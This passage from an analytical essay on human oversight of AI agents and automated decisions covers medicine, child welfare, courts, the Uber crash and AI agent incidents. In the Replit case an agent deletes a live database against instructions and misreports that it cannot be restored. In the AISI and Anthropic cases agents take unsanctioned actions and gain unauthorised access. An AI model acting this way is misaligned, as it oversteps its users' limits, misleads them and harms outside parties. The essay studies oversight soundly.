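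Anthropic estimated that its non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Staff responded by building tools to track the agents and using them to monitor the agents' work. These tools reduce the amount of reading, but the people who design them decide what other staff see.

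The software engineer Lorin Hochstein observes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the agents in this study spend more time waiting for people than working, but that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping them busy matters to the business. The answer affects oversight because a manager who counts waiting as waste will push people to answer faster, although some of that wait may be time someone needs to think.

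Surveys cover more workplaces in less detail. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and technology professionals. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports that most of their organisations limited what agents could do alone and that 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security. This doesn't show that respondents checked the agents' work, since people can worry about an agent and still approve whatever it proposes. Another study asked 73 experienced users about agents and collected 6,623 failures from Reddit posts. According to Moore's (2026) summary in *Journal Club*, its central point is that an agent can complete a task while violating the user's expectations about how to do it. A log that records only completion would count that as a success.

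There is much less evidence from public services. In Anthropic's February study, software engineering made up nearly half of the actions that agents took through its public programming interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because its model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It also warns that supervision may develop differently where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Ruth cannot test a ranking the way a programmer can test code by running it.

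A log from her office might show that she opened the list at 9:02, scrolled to the end and signed at 9:10, but not whether she had read the reasons or was on the telephone. If an interviewer asked, she would probably say, sincerely, that she reads the list every morning. The city could learn more by asking her, on a few random mornings just after she signs, why the twelfth applicant ranked above the thirteenth, which is where the money ran out. If she couldn't answer, she hadn't taken in that part of the list.

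## Field studies and accident reports where a person had the last word

Ruth can't test her list the way a programmer tests code, and doctors, judges and child-protection officers are in a similar position. Researchers have followed such people at work, where wrong decisions hurt someone. But field studies seldom have a clean comparison group, and accident reports start from cases already known to have gone wrong.

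### What 106 older experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

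How well people and an AI did together depended on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task can probably also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse than the AI will often overrule it when it is right.

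These results are dated because the experiments ended before AI agents were in wide use. Most of the systems gave a single recommendation on a single case. The average also mixes very different tasks, and human-AI combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions.

Some newer trials are more encouraging. In Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI system scored the mammograms of about half of roughly 106,000 women and sent most of the scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists still decided whom to call back. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. False positives barely rose, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The trial had no group that relied on the AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists did better than the AI would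 have by itself. But they could see the whole image, and the AI mainly changed where they spent their time.

A study at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi reversed the usual roles by having an AI system check clinicians' work. The clinicians saw patients and wrote their notes as usual, and the system warned them if something in the notes looked wrong. Korom and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians who had the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. Patients did not report significantly better outcomes. OpenAI, whose model the system used, took part in the research. The clinicians formed a view before they saw the AI's, which Ruth never does.

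### A doctor who reviews a stronger system

In October 2026 Microsoft announced results that make the human reviewer's position more awkward, because its AI system diagnosed cases more accurately than physicians did. Its *Building Medical Superintelligence* accompanied a paper in *Science* on the system, MAI-DxO, which works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. On 304 complex cases from a medical journal, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Individual physicians found it in 36% of cases with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

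Nobody in that comparison reviewed the system's answers, but the scores limit how much a reviewer could add. In 100 complex cases, the system would get 83 right, and a doctor with a score of 36% would get 36 right alone. Even if she were right in all 17 cases the system got wrong, her other 19 correct answers would match the system's, leaving 64 cases where the system was right and she was wrong. So when only one of the two is right, the odds against the doctor are at best nearly four to one. If she always replaced the system's answer with her own, accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%.

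The doctor could still help by overruling the system selectively. If she corrected 5 of its 17 errors and changed 4 of its 83 correct answers to wrong ones, the number of correct answers would rise to 84. If she changed 10 correct answers instead of 4, it would fall to 78. Recognising a good diagnosis is easier than thinking of it, so a doctor who sees the system's reasoning might do much better than her unaided score suggests. She might also find the reasoning persuasive even when it is wrong. An older trial gives some cause for worry. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases, and those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those with ordinary resources. The model alone scored about 16 points higher than the group with ordinary resources.

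The system also determines what evidence is available for review. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), an orchestrator coordinates a simulated panel of experts that chooses what to ask the patient and which tests to order. A doctor who sees the file only at the end may have no way to notice a question the panel left out, so she would do better to examine the patient first.

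EconoTimes notes that the benchmark did not include teams of specialists and did not measure treatment or patients' health. Microsoft plans a hospital study that will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. That will show where they disagree, but a separate test would be needed to give doctors the system's answers and count what they change.

A diagnosis is also only part of a medical decision. A patient choosing between two treatments may care more about keeping her job than about a small gain in survival, and a higher diagnostic score doesn't give a machine the right to make that choice for her. The argument for deferring to the system is strong for diagnosis, which is what it was tested on.

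### Child-welfare screeners

The best field evidence that officials can resist a bad score comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. Since 2016 a statistical tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. For a time the fault miscalculated some inputs, so the workers saw wrong scores without knowing it.

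De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was wrong, even where overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval.

The workers probably didn't notice that the score was wrong. They had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, which the score did not take into account, and they could look up the family's history themselves. A worker who has just heard about a serious injury will investigate regardless of whether the score is 4 or 14. This independent information let them avoid following a wrong score without having to detect the error. The workers had also done the job before the county introduced the score, which it presented as an aid to their judgment.

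Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that the same workers also reduced the gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The gap would have been 20 percentage points if the county had followed the tool alone, and it was 9 points with the workers' decisions. Whether this was an improvement depends partly on which investigations were warranted, which the gap doesn't measure.

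### Judges and employment clerks

Judges who are given risk scores can override them and often do. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a pretrial risk score. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that they released somewhat more defendants at first, then gradually moved back towards their old habits. Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

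It is hard to tell whether such overrides are mistakes, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To address this, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a trial that randomly determined whether a judge saw the recommendation, then compared judges' error rates with and without it. The recommendations did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, and replacing the judge with the score would have made those decisions worse.

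Some overrides reflect a person's values rather than a different prediction. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more lenient with young offenders than the state's sentencing tool implied. Youth raises the predicted risk of another crime, but many judges also regard it as a reason for mercy. If a researcher scores those sentences only against reoffending, a value judgment will look like an error. The city could make the same mistake about Ruth if she moved a family up the list for a reason the ranking agent wasn't instructed to consider.

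In Poland's unemployment offices the trouble was the reverse. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles using their answers in an interview, and the profile determined what help they could get. Clerks had the right to change it. According to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, they did so in 0.58% of cases, or about six in every thousand. Clerks had little time, some feared trouble with their superiors, and some thought the computer was more objective than they were. Poland ended the scheme in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis. (Green used evidence of this kind in his case against oversight rules.)

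Information does not fully explain the difference between the clerks and the screeners, since the clerks had met the person and the screeners had heard the caller. The screeners also had time set aside to make an assessment, and their county expected one, while the clerks mostly had a form to complete. It is less clear what the judges lacked. They had information, experience and more independence than any of the others, but they rarely got prompt feedback on whether an override had been wise, and the score was only one of several things they had to weigh.

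Only the screeners are known to have received faulty scores, which weakens the comparison between the three groups. A judge who followed a sound recommendation or a clerk who left a sensible profile alone made no mistake. To compare the groups fairly, researchers would have to know how many faulty scores each one saw.

### Whether supervising wears down the skill it needs

All these officials learned their jobs without the software. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this advantage won't last, and summarize their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge had pointed out that people lose skills they don't use. Mitchell and colleagues think that when an agent does the work, supervisors also lose alertness and the habit of looking for contrary evidence.

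The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's approval, and a tired supervisor approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of quality, training will favour more plans of that kind, which the next supervisor can approve with even less effort. This could happen without anyone intending it. However, the loop is a prediction about how companies use approval data, and the paper does not measure it.

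One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. That explains why agents are harder to supervise, but people may still learn to do it. Programmers in the silent-defect experiment caught far more defects after seeing how their earlier solutions performed. This improvement came within a single session, so it doesn't show what happens over years.

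Much of the paper's evidence concerns people who used AI to write or solve problems, and some of it is self-reported. The most relevant field study is about endoscopists, doctors who search the bowel for growths called adenomas, which can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that highlights suspicious spots. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

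| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, performed without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, performed with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This is worrying because all 19 doctors were experienced and the drop came within months.

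But the last row of the table is odd because the doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had found without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, this sort of AI usually helps doctors find more. One explanation is that the doctors' skill fell so far that the AI made up only half the loss. Another is that something else changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The study had no comparison centre without AI, so it can't show which explanation is right. The researchers also didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier and later periods.

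If the effect is real, three months seems too short for doctors who have done thousands of procedures to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight adenomas, a habit that could fade quickly once they worked alone again. A study that followed the same doctors for a year, with regular AI-free weeks for some of them, could show whether they had formed a habit or lost skill.

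I wouldn't treat the central claim as established, at least for people who supervise AI agents. The endoscopists still did the whole procedure themselves, so an officer who only reads lists might lose more skill than they did, or lose it differently. The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are easy enough to try before the question is settled. Overseers could regularly do the underlying task without AI, or record their own view before seeing the agent's. Managers could plant errors and respond to missed ones with a break, a change of duties or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could turn against staff.

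Ruth might apply the first remedy by ranking ten applications from the original files one morning a week. This would keep her in practice and might also help her find the family in the car.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah reduces oversight on a schedule, whereas most workplaces leave the amount to habit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that an AI system from Nolla Health began prescribing for acne on 5 October, without requiring patients to visit a doctor. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews decisions after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample for later patients.

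Whether a stage could detect errors depends mostly on how common they are. The table gives the chance that a stage includes at least one wrong prescription. The error rates and the sample of 20 are invented.

| Stage | Cases reviewed | If 1 prescription in 100 is wrong | If 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | 100 | 63% | 10% |
| Review afterwards | 400 | 98% | 33% |
| Weekly sample | 20 a week | 18% in a given week | 2% in a given week |

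Only the first stage can protect the patient concerned, and it would catch a system that often chose badly. But it provides little information about rare errors. Even if the physician found nothing wrong in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 prescriptions with no errors found, it could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%.

All these figures assume that the physician recognises every error in front of them. If they notice only half, the 63% in the first row drops to 39%. Approving a hundred mostly sound prescriptions is also likely to cause approval fatigue.

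Review after the fact suits mistakes that can be undone, and most mistakes with acne creams can be. A topical retinoid, if the list includes one, might be an exception, because doctors usually avoid prescribing it in pregnancy. The second stage can also show patterns that no single approval would reveal, such as nearly everybody getting the same treatment. The weekly sample can easily miss rare errors but is useful if the system suddenly gets worse. If an update raised the error rate to 10%, a sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including a wrong prescription in the first week.

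The stages help little if the record is incomplete. If the system never asked about another medicine, the physician may have no reason to ask either. Acne treatments also take weeks or months to work, so a busy service could pass its 500th patient before anyone knew how the first hundred had done. Tying the later stages to patients' results as well as to the number of patients would help with that.

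### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel and could brake or steer at any time. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she was crossing. With 1.2 seconds left it registered an emergency, but Uber had built in a one-second delay to reduce false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

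The driver had the authority to stop the car but could not see that the software was failing to interpret the scene correctly. She could have watched the road, but according to the investigators she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

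They also criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and doing too little about complacency. The company had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever its own system was driving. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. Managers made those decisions and had months to think about them.

Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, since she had some control and didn't use it. But Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that people can't keep watching for long when almost nothing happens, and Uber's safety plan relied on one person to do that.

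### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent several days building an application with Replit's coding agent and posted about it as he went. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

Lemkin had full formal authority and had stated the limit clearly. But the limit existed only in a conversation, and the software let the agent run the command without his approval. He learned of the deletion after it had happened, too late to stop it.

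Most of what he could see afterwards came from the agent, which told him that the data could not be restored. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked. Accounts of the episode often quote the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but that explanation is generated text and poor evidence of the cause.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Both measures work whether or not the user is paying attention. The public record is mainly posts by the customer and the company, with no independent investigation like the one into the Uber crash.

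### The UK testing incident

In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents with open internet access on a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project maintained by outsiders, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from the incident.

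According to Reuters (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the change and posted a public warning. He had no power to reject the change himself. After some pushback, he wondered whether he was accusing someone unfairly, used a chatbot to check his suspicions, and stood by the warning. The project's creator, who had the authority to decide, then rejected the change "for security reasons".

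The creator had unusually good conditions for reviewing the proposed change. They could read it, it could not take effect until they accepted it, and they did not have to decide within seconds. They were not the agent's user and had no task of their own waiting on its work. A stranger had also already pointed to the problem, which is more help than most people get with an approval prompt.

The people officially responsible for the agent did less well at first. The unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July before a general security alert revealed it. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Staff had the authority to stop the agents at any time, but they had no monitoring designed to watch this exercise as it ran. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow because it depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

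By October, AISI had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs its tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It then resumed most of its testing.

| Incident | Who held authority | What they could see | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | The driver over the car; managers over crew and braking | The road, but not the software's confusion | Up to 5.6 seconds; 0.2 after the warning |
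| Replit, 2025 | The customer, by instruction only | The agent's messages | None before the deletion |
| AISI, 2026 | The project's creator over the change; AISI over the agents | The creator saw the change and a warning; AISI had only general monitoring | No fixed limit for the creator; AISI noticed after up to three days |

Ruth's position is closest to the project creator's, because nothing happens until she signs. But nobody posts a warning beside the list, and the file that would worry her isn't attached.

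### Reports of twenty-second reviews in Gaza

The most serious claims about hurried approval concern military targets, and what happened is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

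The Israeli military denied this, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

The two accounts may partly describe different stages. Twenty seconds could be the last step of a long examination, though the officers' account implies that it was close to the whole examination. Records of what each analyst opened, and for how long, might settle this, but the military has not published them.

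If the officers are right, checking that a target is male could catch only one kind of error, which is the system picking out a woman. It would miss cases where the system picked out a man because he had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone. The officer would have formal authority over whether to kill the target but almost no way to judge whether the killing was justified.

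### Why incident reports can't give rates

Incident reports can't show how often the person with the last word stops a harmful action, because they leave out most of the harmful actions that were stopped and most of those that weren't. Reviewers don't usually publicize the bad changes they reject, and nobody reports a bad change that goes unnoticed.

Suppose agents propose 100 harmful changes and reviewers stop 70 of them. Five of the 70 become public because they were unusual. Of the 30 that get through, ten cause visible damage and reach the news. A reader of the 15 published cases would conclude that reviewers miss two in three harmful changes, when they actually miss three in ten. If damage were harder to trace than rejections, the published cases would make reviewers look better than they are.

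Even a complete count can be misleading. In the UK incident, 10 of 122 runs (8%) included a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. But AISI had switched off some safety filters, some of the tasks were misconfigured, and most of the actions came from one line of activity by one agent. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Searches also miss some incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Few organisations could search on that scale, so a company that reports four incidents may simply have searched more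 thoroughly than one that reports none.

Databases that collect press stories add errors. The OECD's entry on the UK incident, *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), is dated 20 August, when the press story came out, more than three weeks after the event. Its AI-generated summary also wrongly lists a British government lab as the AI's developer. The lab was testing a model made by Anthropic, so anyone who used the summary to count incidents by developer would attribute this one to the lab.
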